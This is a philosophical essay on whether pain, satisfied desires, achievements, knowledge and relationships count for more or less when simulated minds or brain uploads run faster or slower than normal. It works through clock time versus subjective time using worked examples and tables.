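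Amounts of thought also have no obvious unit of measurement. Humans are similar enough for rough comparisons, but Mogensen likens comparing very different minds to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This problem doesn't arise when the same simulated brain runs at two speeds, because it has the same thoughts on both runs.

### The rate of perceptual frames

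The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed in the nineteenth century that experience is a series of separate frames, and that we measure time by how quickly they follow one another. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme defended a modern version in 2014. In her view, whatever appears in a single frame seems to last one subjective unit of time, so an event perceived over 20 frames feels twice as long as one perceived over 10.

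Mogensen cites several experiments in support of frames. In 2020 Herzog and colleagues described one in which people watched a stream of vertical lines, some with a small sideways offset. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled each other out if they occurred within 450 milliseconds. But when there were three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled. The second and third were 160 milliseconds apart, so if the brain combined everything within a sliding window, they should have interacted too. This suggests that the brain gathers visual information for about 450 milliseconds, produces a conscious result and then starts again.

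Other evidence points to much shorter frames. Some researchers connect them with the brain's alpha rhythm, which has 8 to 12 cycles per second. Mioni and colleagues found in 2020 that they could lengthen or shorten people's judgments of duration by speeding up or slowing down this rhythm with a weak electric current. A second would contain about two 450-millisecond frames but about ten alpha-cycle frames, so the two lines of evidence may be about different things. White reviewed the overall case for discrete frames and found it unpersuasive.

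The animal evidence mostly concerns flicker fusion, the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady.

| Animal | Flicker-fusion rate | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | About 60 per second | 1 |
| Pied flycatcher (a small bird) | 146 per second | 2.4 |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 per second | 3.3–5.8 |

Some of these animals also react very quickly. Mogensen mentions that an assassin fly's nervous system can process an image and prepare a response in 6 to 9 milliseconds, while human photoreceptors need 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling to the brain. According to a report by Rethink Priorities, the quality of an experience is "the product of its valence, phenomenal intensity, and subjective rate of experience". By this formula, if flicker fusion measured the subjective rate, a flycatcher's pain would count for 2.4 times as much per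 clock hour as an equally intense human pain.

How finely an animal perceives changes is probably at best weak evidence about how long things feel to it. Lee notes that we can hear much finer differences in time than we can see, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Closing our eyes greatly reduces the information we take in, but it doesn't make time seem to speed up.

Kalish rejects the frame-rate theory with a version of the jet-lag argument. If more frames per second made experience run faster while the rest of the mind kept its old pace, someone could experience a conversation before it happened. Kalish concludes that extra frames only add detail unless thought speeds up with them, much as filming a ten-minute talk at a higher frame rate doesn't make the talk longer. But Merino-Rajme's theory is about how long events feel, not when we experience them. A conversation could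 take up more frames and feel longer while each remark still reached the listener at the right moment. Still, the argument does seem to show that frame rate isn't the speed of a mind.

### Why more frames might mean more pain

Mogensen rejects the argument that pain consists of frames and that more frames must therefore mean more pain, because continuous minds seem possible and would have no frames to count. There must then be some other reason why it is bad for a pain to fill more frames, and Mogensen considers two.

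One possible reason is that a mind with faster frames feels more of a pain's ups and downs. Some philosophers think pain gets worse at an increasing rate as it becomes more intense. Suppose a pain's badness is the square of its intensity, and its intensity switches rapidly between 2 and 8. A mind fast enough to feel each change has an average badness of (4 + 64)/2 = 34. A slower mind that feels only the average intensity, 5, has a badness of 25. But Mogensen admits it is pure conjecture that slower minds feel the average. The explanation also doesn't apply to a steady pain, which feels the same however finely one perceives it.

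The other possible reason is that frames are separated by gaps in which we feel nothing. If the frames stay the same length and the gaps shrink, pain fills more of each second. The limit of 1 + *y*/*x* from the earlier example of an upload's circuits applies here too. If a human percept, meaning one frame of experience, lasts 50 milliseconds and is followed by a 50-millisecond gap, closing the gaps can at most double the pain.

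| Percepts per second | Longest each percept can be | Time in pain per second | Pain by duration, relative to normal | Pain by number of percepts, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (normal) | 50 ms | 500 ms | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 50 ms | 750 ms | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 50 ms | 1,000 ms | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 25 ms | 1,000 ms | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 ms | 1,000 ms | 2 | 100 |

At 20 percepts per second there are no gaps left. Beyond that the percepts have to get shorter, so even a hundredfold increase in the frame rate only doubles the time in pain. Mogensen points out that this explanation doesn't really support the view that felt duration matters, because the pain gets worse by filling more clock time.

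It is doubtful whether experience has gaps. Mogensen notes that experience could work like a liquid crystal display, which holds each image until the next replaces it, and Herzog's results fit this possibility as well as they fit gaps. Kalish adds that nobody seems to have found a part of the brain that switches on and off in the right way.

Michael St. Jules, whose reply Kalish discusses, points out that the limit disappears if frames are instantaneous. Instants have no length to add up, so one would have to count them, as in the last column of the table. Twice as many frames would then always mean twice as much pain, as the subjective-time view requires. Instantaneous frames would also be a serious problem for the clock-time view, because any number of separate instants has a total duration of zero. On that view, a mind with such frames would apparently never have any pain, however much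 it suffered.

This is a good reply, but it depends on an unlikely picture of experience. The brain events that seem to produce experience, such as a neuron firing, all take time. Kalish also observes that there is no obvious reason why the frames of different senses would be in step. If the frames of vision and touch were instantaneous and out of step, they would almost never coincide, so we would hardly ever see something and feel a pain at the same moment.

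### When everything in a simulation speeds up

The evidence about accidents and animals concerns minds that share a world with slower or faster things, but in a closed simulation, the mind's thoughts, its perceptual frames and the events it perceives all speed up together. To see the difference, suppose someone hears a metronome that clicks once a second, and at normal speed has two thoughts and ten perceptual frames per second.

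| Case | Thoughts per clock second | Thoughts per click | Frames per clock second | Frames per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Only thoughts ten times faster | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Whole mind ten times faster, coupled | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Whole mind ten times faster, closed | 20 | 2 | 100 | 10 |

In the coupled simulation, ten times as many thoughts and frames fit between clicks, so the metronome seems very slow on both theories. In the closed simulation, the metronome is part of the program, so it also speeds up and clicks ten times per clock second. Each interval contains as many thoughts and frames as it does at normal speed, so it feels just as long.

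Phillips discusses a similar case from Christopher Peacocke, called Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. Peacocke uses it to argue that a person on Earth and that person's counterpart there would experience durations differently. Phillips thinks they would experience durations in exactly the same way, and David Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that we experience only relative times. If Peacocke is right, people in a fast closed simulation experience durations differently from us, although nothing they say or do will ever show it. Phillips's answer seems more plausible, at least for anyone who already accepts that a simulation could be conscious because of how it functions.

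One medical case gives some support to the idea that we need something to compare ourselves with to notice our own speed. Arstila describes a patient whose movements had become very slow because of Parkinson's disease. They seemed normal to the patient, except when the patient saw from a clock how long they took. A closed simulation has no such clock, because every clock in it speeds up or slows down along with its inhabitants.

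Whether felt duration changes in a closed simulation depends on the comparison. In a replay, it stays the same because each event comes with the same thoughts and the same number of frames. In a fixed-interval comparison, the faster mind lives through more events, each of which feels as long as usual. An hour on the outside clock therefore contains more felt time in total, though time never feels slow.

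This limits Mogensen's argument about racing thoughts, which is that a pain isn't worse just because our thoughts move faster relative to the events around us. In a closed simulation, a fast upload's thoughts don't outpace the events around it. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still hold that an hour of pain is worse for a fast upload, because the upload goes through more of a painful life in that hour, not because the hour seems to pass more slowly.

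The gap model, however, supports the subjective-time view even less here than its limit suggests. When the whole mind runs ten times faster, the percepts and the gaps both shrink from 50 milliseconds to 5, so pain still fills only half of each clock hour.

People who favour subjective time would probably do better to stop appealing to how long a pain feels. Two uploads could both run at ten times normal speed and have the same steady pain for one clock minute, one in a closed simulation and the other watching a clock in the outside world, whose second hand appears to move at a tenth of its usual speed. The minute feels slow only to the upload watching the clock. That upload might be more miserable as a result, but if both are equally distressed, it is hard to believe that the pain itself is worse for one of them. If speed makes a pain worse, it seems to do so for both uploads, and the amount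 of processing is a more plausible reason than any feeling of slowness.

But if we give up felt duration, it is harder to explain why subjective duration matters. It seems obvious that how a pain feels matters, and much less obvious that the number of processing steps behind it does. Mogensen could ask why those steps, like racing thoughts, should make a steady pain any worse.

But we can ask the same thing about clock time. For somebody in a closed simulation, the clock duration of a pain is how far the hands move on a clock outside their world, and nothing they feel or remember depends on it. Described this way, it doesn't sound important either. A defender of the clock-time view will say that this description leaves out the main point, that the person is in pain the whole time the hands are moving. A defender of subjective time can similarly say that a count of processing steps leaves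 out that being in pain consists in going through those steps. Mogensen's method works fairly well against the idea that racing thoughts make a pain worse, but it doesn't seem to show whether clock time or processing is what matters.

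## Desires held and satisfied at different speeds

Much of the argument about pain concerns what the sufferer feels and for how long. Most of this need not matter on desire theories. On the standard versions, a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, even if the person feels no fulfilment (Heathwood, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, 2014).

Speed could still affect how much a satisfied desire is worth if a desire counts for more the longer someone has it. Heathwood reports that most desire theorists think stronger desires count for more, but that there is less agreement about whether duration matters.

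### Counting desires and timing them

On the simplest approach, wellbeing depends on the number of satisfied desires. In *The Subject in Subjective Time*, Kalish points out that compressing or stretching a life then makes no difference, because the number stays the same. Weighting each desire by its strength doesn't change this, since the strengths stay the same too.

Counting satisfied desires also suits people who doubt that a satisfied desire benefits anyone at a particular time. If you want something today and it happens next year, it is hard to say when you benefit. *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013), a philosophy blog post, questions whether benefits need to have a date at all. If they don't, they may not have a duration either, in which case changing the mind's speed couldn't lengthen or shorten them.

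The main weakness of counting desires is that it is unclear what counts as one desire. Someone who wants tea every morning for five years might have one satisfied desire or more than 1,800. A wish to stay healthy for fifty years would count only once, the same as a wish for a biscuit, unless it was given more weight for being stronger. Desire theorists therefore have some reason to count duration as well.

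Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, does so by defending the "time-of-desire" view. On this view, something that happens at any time is good for a person at exactly those times when the person desires it:

*p* is good for *x* at *t* if and only if *x* desires *p* at *t*.

Suppose that in 2008 you want to climb Mount Everest, and you climb it in 2010. Dorsey thinks the climb was already good for you in 2008. He thinks this explains why desires held for longer are more significant, since "they affect the welfare value of more times throughout a person's life".

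Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a different theory in three theses:

1. Every satisfaction of a basic desire is good in itself for the person, and every frustration of one is bad. A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake.
2. The value of a satisfaction equals the intensity of the desire, and the value of a frustration equals minus the intensity.
3. The value of a life, or part of a life, is the sum of these values.

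Heathwood adds that a desire is satisfied only if you get the thing while you want it. If you want fame today but get it tomorrow, when you no longer want it, your desire is not satisfied. It matters "how long the concurrent desiring and getting last", but not how long you wanted the thing beforehand.

The three theses don't mention duration, but a footnote suggests a way to include it. To handle desires that change in intensity, Heathwood proposes treating a desire as occurring at an instant or over a very brief interval. Five years of having what you want then consist of many brief satisfactions. If the intervals are equally long, the satisfactions add up to a total proportional to intensity multiplied by duration.

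### One desire at two speeds

Suppose Ines lives in a closed simulation. At 37 she forms a desire to spend the years from 40 to 45 in a cottage by the sea. She does so, and the desire stays equally strong until she turns 45. She has the desire for eight subjective years and lives in the cottage for the last five of them. The table compares a run at normal speed with a replay at ten times normal speed.

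| What is measured | Normal speed | Ten times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires | 1 | 1 |
| Wanting and having together, in clock years | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wanting and having together, in subjective years | 5 | 5 |
| Wanting, in clock years | 8 | 0.8 |
| Wanting, in subjective years | 8 | 8 |

Heathwood's theory uses the second or third row, and Dorsey's uses the fourth or fifth. In this replay, Ines is equally well off on both runs whether we count her desires or measure them in subjective time.

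Counting satisfied desires and measuring satisfaction in subjective time can give different results when two speeds are compared over the same clock time. If Ines spends one clock year at ten times normal speed, she has time for about ten times as many passing wishes to come true, so both measures rise about tenfold. But if all she wants is to stay healthy, and she does, the count is one at both speeds, while her satisfaction lasts ten times as long in subjective time at the faster speed.

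Mogensen cites Dorsey and Heathwood to show that duration may matter for goods other than pleasure, so the choice between clock time and subjective time arises for these goods too. Mogensen does not pursue that choice. Dorsey and Heathwood were not writing about fast minds, but their reasons give some guidance about which duration should count.

Dorsey's argument starts from ordinary remarks about parts of lives, such as that somebody had a good childhood or is having a bad day, so "more times" may mean more parts of a life rather than more clock time. Ines's childhood takes less than two clock years on the fast run, but it has as many days and birthdays as before. If the relevant times are parts of a life, a desire affects just as many of them at any speed.

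Dorsey has two main reasons for thinking that a desire benefits people while they have it. The first is that a benefit shouldn't be alien to the person who receives it, so it shouldn't come at a time when they don't care about it. This doesn't settle whether to measure the benefit in clock time or subjective time, because Ines cares about the cottage at every moment of her eight years on either measure. The second is that desires can benefit people who never experience their fulfilment. So we can't defend subjective time by arguing that Ines's half a clock year in the cottage counts as five years because it feels like five.

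A better argument for subjective time is based on why long-held desires seem more important. Plausibly, it is partly because they have shaped someone's plans and survived many chances to reconsider, both of which happen at the mind's own pace. At 1,000 times normal speed, Ines would want her cottage for only about three days by an outside clock, but it would be strange to dismiss her desire as a passing whim. This argument goes beyond Dorsey's own explanation, though, and it doesn't apply to a desire that somebody keeps for years without thinking about it.

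The clock-time version of Dorsey's view also oddly implies that a failed desire is worse for a person the longer they held it. Dorsey's example is a person who wants from the age of 30 not to get Alzheimer's disease. In one life the disease starts at 50, and in the other it starts at 79. Both lives end at 80, and the desire ends when the disease begins. The desire lasts 20 years in the first life and 49 in the second, so in this one respect the second life is worse. Dorsey accepts this, but adds that most people would also want the illness to be short, and that the long illness would frustrate many other desires.

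Now suppose that the person is an upload, the disease will start at 79, and the operators run the years from 50 to 79 at ten times normal speed. The doomed desire then lasts 20 + 2.9 = 22.9 years by the clock instead of 49. On the clock-time version, the operators have removed more than half of this harm, but it is hard to see how they have helped, since the upload has all the same hopes and the same disappointment.

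Pauses are an even bigger problem for the clock-time view with desires than with pain. A defender of the view can say that a paused mind feels nothing, so a pause adds no pain. But people seem to keep their desires when they feel nothing. Someone in a dreamless sleep still wants to be a good parent. If a paused upload also keeps its desires, a 1,000-year pause could give it 1,000 years of satisfaction from any desire that stays fulfilled in the outside world. One could reply that a desire requires a working mind, and that a sleeping brain is still working while a paused program is not. But it isn't obvious why this difference matters, since both would act on the desire again once woken or restarted.

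Heathwood's reasons are less decisive. The requirement that wanting and getting overlap is meant partly to deal with what Sidgwick called Dead Sea apples, things that we no longer want once we have them. This explains why the desire has to survive but not how to measure its survival. An hour seems a poor unit for the desires of a mind that a computer runs at one step per day, because nothing happens in that mind for most of any given hour. This weakens the support that the brief intervals in the footnote might seem to give clock time. But getting what you want is partly a fact about the world, so a defender of clock time could say that Ines has her cottage for longer on a slow run.

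Someone could avoid the problem of pauses by accepting the view, defended in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, that people benefit at a given time only if they are aware at that time that they want something and that they have it. A paused upload that is aware of nothing would then gain nothing. But the benefit would depend on a conscious state, so all the puzzles about how long an experience lasts would still arise.

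On balance, subjective time seems to fit desires better than clock time does. But counting accounts for replays just as well, and it does not require us to decide when anyone has a desire.

### Waiting for something in the outside world

Ines's cottage speeds up along with her, but a mind in a coupled simulation may want something whose speed doesn't change with the mind's. Suppose Omar is an upload whose friend in the outside world is seriously ill and will recover in ten clock years. Omar will wait 100 subjective years for the recovery if he runs at ten times normal speed, but only one if he runs at a tenth of normal speed.

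Suppose also that the friend stays well for 20 clock years after recovering. Throughout these 30 years, Omar wants the friend to be well, with a constant intensity of 1. On Heathwood's theory, this desire is frustrated during the illness and satisfied afterwards. In the table, each year of frustration counts as −1 and each year of satisfaction as +1.

| Omar's speed | Frustration, in subjective years | Satisfaction, in subjective years | Total by subjective time | Total by clock time |
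|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 | 2 | +1 | +10 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | +10 | +10 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | +100 | +10 |

If we measure by subjective time, speeding Omar up multiplies the total, whether it is positive or negative. If the friend died two years after recovering, the total at ten times normal speed would be −100 + 20 = −80, instead of −8 at normal speed. If we measure by the clock, Omar's speed makes no difference.

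The time-of-desire view gives a stranger result. Suppose that during the illness Omar wants the friend to recover eventually. The friend does recover, so Omar benefits throughout the wait. The wait lasts ten clock years at any speed, but it lasts one subjective year on the slow run and 100 on the fast run. In subjective time, the same recovery is then worth 100 times as much to Omar on the fast run, purely because the wait was subjectively longer.

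Dorsey considers a similar worry from the philosopher Ben Bradley about a pianist, Kate, who practises hard for a month before a triumphant concert. It seems odd that the concert could make her better off during the weeks of practice. Dorsey replies that Kate gave up other things she wanted, such as evenings with friends, so those weeks may still have been worse for her overall. Similarly, Omar probably wants the friend to recover soon, and the illness frustrates that desire for a century. This makes the result less strange, but the result still implies that one part of Omar's life goes better because of the delay.

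These effects are distinct from changes in whether or when Omar gets what he wants. A person might well stop caring about a friend during a wait of 100 subjective years. Suppose Omar stops after 30 subjective years, which is three clock years into the illness. On Heathwood's theory, the recovery then does not benefit him. On Dorsey's, it is still good for him during the time he wanted it. Any loss here is an instrumental effect of the speed, which lengthened his subjective wait.

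Speed can also affect whether the friend recovers. On the fast run, Omar could become an expert on the disease and might find a treatment within a few clock years, while on the slow run he would barely have time to read about it. These differences could easily matter more to Omar than anything in the table, but they don't show that speed changes what a given recovery is worth to him.

To isolate that question, we have to suppose that the friend recovers on the same date and that Omar keeps wanting this until it happens. A century of waiting still sounds much worse than a year, but this may be mostly because of the worry and grief we imagine Omar feeling, which are unpleasant in themselves as well as signs of an unmet desire.

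Parfit's case of the stranger, which Heathwood discusses, involves much less distress. You meet a sick stranger and strongly want them to be cured. You never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without your knowledge. Parfit finds it implausible that this makes your life go better, though some desire theorists accept that it does. Suppose those theorists are right, and that Omar met the stranger and kept a calm, steady hope for ten clock years. It seems doubtful that the cure does 100 times as much for him if he ran fast as it does if he ran slowly. It seems more natural to count one satisfied desire at either speed.

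### Desires about speed

Measuring wellbeing by counting satisfied desires raises a further problem when minds are very fast. Parfit imagines giving you an addictive drug that makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which you can always satisfy at once. If we add up satisfied desires, the drug seems to make your life better. The operators of an upload with this addiction could run it at 1,000 times normal speed and produce about 365,000 of these satisfied desires in a single clock year.

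Parfit concludes that we should count only global desires, which are about someone's whole life or a large part of it. On this view, Ines's life is equally good for her at any speed, as long as it is the life she wants and she has no desires about the speed itself. Heathwood notes the drawback that some people and animals may have no desires about their lives as a whole.

A reader who replied to Kalish suggested that we should care about subjective or clock time only as far as it fits or conflicts with the preferences of those affected. The reader cares about both, because they think it would be bad to miss time in which they could change the world.

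This seems plausible for a mind that never learns its speed and has no wishes about it. If Ines wants her cottage, her family and a long life, by which she means many birthdays in her own world, she gets all of this at any speed. But suppose she wants her life to last eighty years by the clocks of the most basic physical world, which she assumes she lives in. At ten times normal speed, her eighty years will take only eight by those clocks, so her desire will fail even though she never finds out.

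Whether this is bad for Ines depends on whether people can be harmed by something they are unaware of, a familiar dispute that has little to do with speed. Many people think a secret affair harms the betrayed spouse even if the spouse never finds out and nothing else changes. They should probably say that Ines is worse off too. Those who think people benefit only from what they are aware of might say that she loses nothing.

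Ines might also have no view about her speed but be horrified if she learned of it. Some desire theorists count what people would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts. On that view, slowing her down could benefit her even though she has no desire for it. James Griffin objects that a better-informed version of himself might love caviar, but giving caviar to the actual Griffin, who hasn't acquired the taste, doesn't benefit him. Secretly slowing down Ines's simulation seems to do her even less good, since she couldn't notice the change.

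The reader's suggestion is to respect what people want about time, but this leaves open the more basic question of how much each desire counts. A baby in pain presumably has no view about how time should be measured. It just wants the pain to stop for as long as the pain lasts. A desire theorist still has to time the frustrated desire or count it to say how bad a longer pain is for the baby.

Adults can run into the same problem. Suppose someone cares only about clock time, and so would rather have ten subjective years of agony that pass in one clock second than a minute of equally intense agony at normal speed. The suggestion seems to imply that she should get what she prefers. But she would then spend ten subjective years desperately wanting the agony to stop. This desire may not outweigh her original preference if it is measured by the clock, since it lasts only a second, but in subjective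 time it lasts about five million times as long as it would have at normal speed. Her preference about clocks can't settle which measure to use, because the measure determines how much weight that preference gets.

The case is easier when a mind wants more clock time to act on the world. Suppose Omar has 50 subjective years left and wants to protect a forest for centuries. At ten times normal speed he would last five clock years, and at a tenth of normal speed he would last 500. But at the slower speed he would have only six minutes of thought per clock hour, so he might respond too late to a fire. He should probably run slowly most of the time and speed up in emergencies.

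Heathwood's theory counts only basic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. In his example, someone wants to turn on a CD player just to hear the music, and only hearing the music makes them better off. Omar wants clock time only as a means of protecting the forest, so its value to him is instrumental. If the forest would have survived without him, the extra centuries did not benefit him unless he found other uses for them.

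Someone might also have a basic desire about speed, such as wanting, for its own sake, to grow old in step with the people she loves. Running her faster would then affect her wellbeing constitutively, because it would frustrate this desire even if nothing else went wrong. But the harm need not grow in proportion to *k*. If she wants only to age at the same rate as they do, her desire is just as completely frustrated at twice normal speed as at 1,000 times, and how bad this is at any moment depends on how much she cares about it.

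## Achievements, knowledge and relationships at different speeds

As Kalish notes, replaying a life at another speed doesn't change how many achievements or satisfied desires it contains. Suppose Mara, a mathematician in a closed simulation, proves 20 theorems in a career of 40 subjective years. If the operators replay her life at ten times normal speed, her career takes four clock years and she still proves 20 theorems.

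The number of theorems does change if we hold clock time fixed. If Mara runs at ten times normal speed for 40 clock years, she has 400 subjective years to work in. She can prove about 200 theorems in that time if she stays healthy and doesn't run out of problems. Each theorem is worth as much as before, so speed is only instrumental here, in that it gives her time to prove more of them.

This assumes that all achievements arrive at Mara's own pace, but some don't. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, lists cultivating a bonsai tree among typical achievements. Suppose Mara also uses a robot to grow real bonsai trees in the outside world, one after another, and each takes 20 clock years.

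| Mara's run | Theorems | Bonsai trees |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years at normal speed | 20 | 2 |
| 40 subjective years at ten times normal speed | 20 | 0 |
| 40 clock years at ten times normal speed | 200 | 2 |

Counting achievements also gives growing a bonsai the same weight as proving a theorem. We need to know what makes achievements valuable before we can say whether a change of speed makes a single achievement greater or smaller.

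### Whether effort takes clock time

Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in a product. The product need not be valuable in itself. Paula Radcliffe's record marathon was a great achievement, though being past a finish line has no value of its own. Difficulty matters more than the product, so climbing Mount Everest is an achievement but taking a helicopter to the top hardly is. Bradford thinks difficulty is valuable because difficult activities exercise the will, a characteristic human capacity, much as competence exercises reason.

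Speeding Mara up gets her to her theorem sooner, but she still does all the work, unlike a climber who takes a helicopter to the summit. On a fast replay she makes the same false starts and has to resist the same temptation to give up.

The effect of speed on the amount of effort is less obvious. Von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, calculates absolute effort by multiplying the average intensity of the work by the time spent on it, and Bradford's book uses a unit called the "eff-minute". Both measures depend on whether we count subjective minutes or clock minutes. Suppose Mara spends five subjective years on a doctoral thesis while running at 1,000 times normal speed. This takes 44 hours of clock time, so if we count clock minutes, her thesis involves a thousandth of the effort it would have taken at normal speed. As Massin (2024) explains in *The nature and difficulty of physical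 efforts*, Bradford counts an activity as difficult only if it requires enough intense effort. Counted in clock minutes, Mara's thesis might therefore no longer be difficult enough to be an achievement, which is very hard to believe.

Bradford's theory also seems to fit subjective minutes better. According to *Agents and Achievement*, a paper about the book, Bradford holds that a given activity requires the same number of intense eff-minutes whoever does it. This can't be true of clock minutes if minds run at different speeds. *Agents and Achievement* also says that Bradford compares the effort an activity requires with the average for activities of that kind. If everyone in Mara's simulation is equally fast and we take the average from them, the effort her thesis requires exceeds that average by the same proportion in subjective or clock minutes. Clock minutes are a problem only when we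 compare her with people outside the simulation.

Other measures of effort don't depend on the unit of time. Massin argues that the difficulty of a physical effort depends partly on a person's strength and fatigue, and suggests representing these factors by the ratio of the force the person exerts to the most they could exert at that moment. When someone in a closed simulation lifts a virtual weight, both forces are simulated, so the ratio is the same at every speed.

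Von Kriegstein thinks that another ratio matters most for achievement:

Percentage-effort = effort exerted ÷ the most effort the person could have exerted in the time available

The time available runs from when the person adopts the goal to the last moment they could reach it. This explains why swimming 1,000 metres is more of an achievement for a third-grader than for Michael Phelps, since the child has to get closer to her limit. If Mara's speed is constant, switching from clock time to subjective time multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by *k*, so on this account her effort in a replay is the same in either kind of time.

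Percentage-effort has an odd implication when clock time is fixed, though. Suppose Mara starts her career with a long list of theorems to prove and works as hard as she can until she dies 40 clock years later. At normal speed she proves 20 theorems, each taking 5% of her available effort. At ten times normal speed she proves 200, each taking 0.5%. The percentages add up to 100 in both cases, so on this measure the extra 180 theorems add nothing.

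Von Kriegstein isn't committed to adding the percentages up, and says that effort is only one of the factors that make an achievement great. But he accepts a similar result about lifespan. If two people reach the same open-ended goal with the same absolute effort and one of them dies at thirty, the one who died young has in one sense achieved more, because she put more of herself into it. For the same reason, each of the fast Mara's theorems may be a slightly smaller achievement, but it would be strange to conclude that her career as a whole was no greater.

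### A cure with a deadline

External time pressure has a much larger effect. Suppose Priya, an upload, wants to find a cure for an epidemic within 100 clock days, after which it will be too late for the patients. Finding the cure requires 1,200 hours of thought at full intensity and, unrealistically, no waiting for laboratory results. Priya is awake for 16 hours of each subjective day.

| Priya's speed | Waking hours before the deadline | Share of them the cure requires | Cure in time? |
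|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 800 | 150% | No |
| 1 | 1,600 | 75% | Yes |
| 10 | 16,000 | 7.5% | Yes |

By von Kriegstein's measure, Priya needs only a tenth as much percentage-effort to find the cure when she runs at ten times normal speed, even though she does exactly the same work. He accepts this kind of result for two neighbours who work equally hard but set themselves different deadlines. It seems fair enough here too, because finishing with more than 90 days to spare is less of a feat than finishing with 25.

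This hardly matters compared with the half-speed case, in which the patients die. Bradford accepts that a valuable product makes an achievement more valuable, and a cure loses most of its value if it arrives too late. Mara's theorem, by contrast, is just as true and took her just as much work whatever the date is in the outside world.

Speed could matter in another way if minds compete. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) analyses difficulty in terms of competition, and argues that this explains the achievements of artists who create great works without much effort better than Bradford's theory does. If the value of an achievement depends on how one compares with rivals, we need a way to compare fast minds with slow ones. An upload running at ten times normal speed will usually beat an equally talented human to a proof. She may win a prize for this, but it doesn't show that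 she is the better mathematician. A fairer contest would give both the same amount of subjective time.

### Gaining knowledge and having it

How a change of speed affects the value of knowledge depends on whether that value lies in gaining knowledge or in having it. Some philosophers, including John Greco and Ernest Sosa, regard knowledge as a kind of achievement, in which a person reaches the truth through their own cognitive ability. Bradford thinks this is circular, because achievement requires competence and competence already involves knowledge. But one could value learning for its own sake without calling it an achievement. Whether or not learning is an achievement, we can count discoveries as we counted theorems, and a replay contains as many as the original.

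If having knowledge is what matters, how long you have it may matter too. The book chapter *Well-Being and Time* argues that the goods that make up wellbeing don't lose value over time, so Plato was right that we should want to possess the good eternally. If knowledge is one of those goods, it is presumably better to know something for 50 years than for five. Suppose Mara understands a beautiful theorem from the age of 30 until she dies at 80. At 1,000 times normal speed, those 50 years take about 18 clock days.

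Knowing something isn't an activity with an obvious pace, since people go on knowing things while they are asleep. Clock time might therefore suit knowledge better than it suits effort, but it would give very slow minds a great deal of value from knowledge they could barely use. In AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates how slowly it would be worth running emulations, which are uploads of human brains. Because storage costs limit the savings from slowing down, his middle estimate for the slowest emulations is a ten-billionth of human speed.

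At that speed, one subjective second takes about 317 years. An emulation that knew some geometry would keep that knowledge for three centuries but have only about a second of thought in which to use it. AI Impacts remarks that at such speeds "immortality looks a lot like dying", and it is hard to see how having the knowledge for longer would benefit the emulation.

Knowledge of the outside world can also go out of date. For an upload running at a thousandth of normal speed, a president's four-year term lasts about a day and a half, so much of what it believes about politics will soon be false. At 1,000 times normal speed, one day's news stays current for nearly three subjective years. Speed matters only instrumentally here, by changing how long the upload's beliefs remain true.

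### Which decades of a friendship count

It seems plausible that a love that lasts for decades means more than one that lasts for months. If two people live at the same speed, the time that matters is surely the time they experience. Suppose Nora and Sam are married for 40 subjective years in a closed simulation running at 1,000 times normal speed. The marriage lasts about 15 days by the outside clock, but it is still a long marriage, because they have raised children together and nursed each other through illnesses.

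Long relationships seem valuable largely because of this shared history and the trust that comes from it, both of which build up at the pace of the people involved. If the operators paused Nora and Sam for 1,000 years, the couple would gain no shared history or trust during the pause. Kalish suggests that both duration and the number of crucial events might matter for goods like these. A replay of the marriage preserves both if we measure duration in subjective time.

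Bradford also counts flourishing relationships as achievements, since they are difficult to cultivate. On this view, the earlier points about effort apply to relationships too. Nora and Sam's marriage takes as much work on the fast run as it would at normal speed.

It is harder to say which decades count when friends run at different speeds. Suppose Nora now runs at 1,000 times normal speed in a coupled simulation and talks to her human friend Leo for an hour each week.

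| | For Leo | For Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Leo pauses for a minute | 1 minute | Almost 17 hours |
| A conversation | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| The gap between conversations | About a week | About 19 years |
| A friendship of 40 clock years | 40 years | 40,000 years |

If we measure the friendship in each person's subjective time, it lasts 1,000 times as long for Nora and is apparently worth 1,000 times as much to her. This is hard to accept, because they share the same conversations and Nora spends most of her extra time waiting. By the clock, the friendship lasts 40 years for both of them, but that measure seems natural only because Leo happens to live at that pace. If Leo were an upload running at 500 times normal speed, neither of them would experience the friendship as 40 years long. It may be better to measure a friendship by what the friends do together. The slower friend's speed would then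 largely determine how much friendship there can be.

Nora could slow down to normal speed whenever they talk. This would remove the long pauses, but she would still wait about 19 years between conversations, and few friendships would survive that. To live in step with Leo, she would also have to run at his speed for most of the week. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, Hanson expects those who talk often to choose similar speeds. If both friends are emulations, the slower one can also move to faster hardware for a while, which a human friend can't do.

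For this reason, running an upload at the wrong speed without its consent could seriously harm it. A Gizmodo article on Anders Sandberg's work about the ethics of brain emulation discusses "time-rate rights", such as whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. Such a right would do little for Nora and Sam, who run at the same speed as each other and their children, but it would matter a great deal to an upload whose family was still biological. If a 35-year-old mother with a five-year-old child ran at ten times normal speed for three clock years, she would be 65 in subjective years and her child would be eight.

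At very slow speeds, friendship with anyone at normal speed becomes impossible. At Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest emulations, a friend's 80-year life would pass in a quarter of a subjective second.

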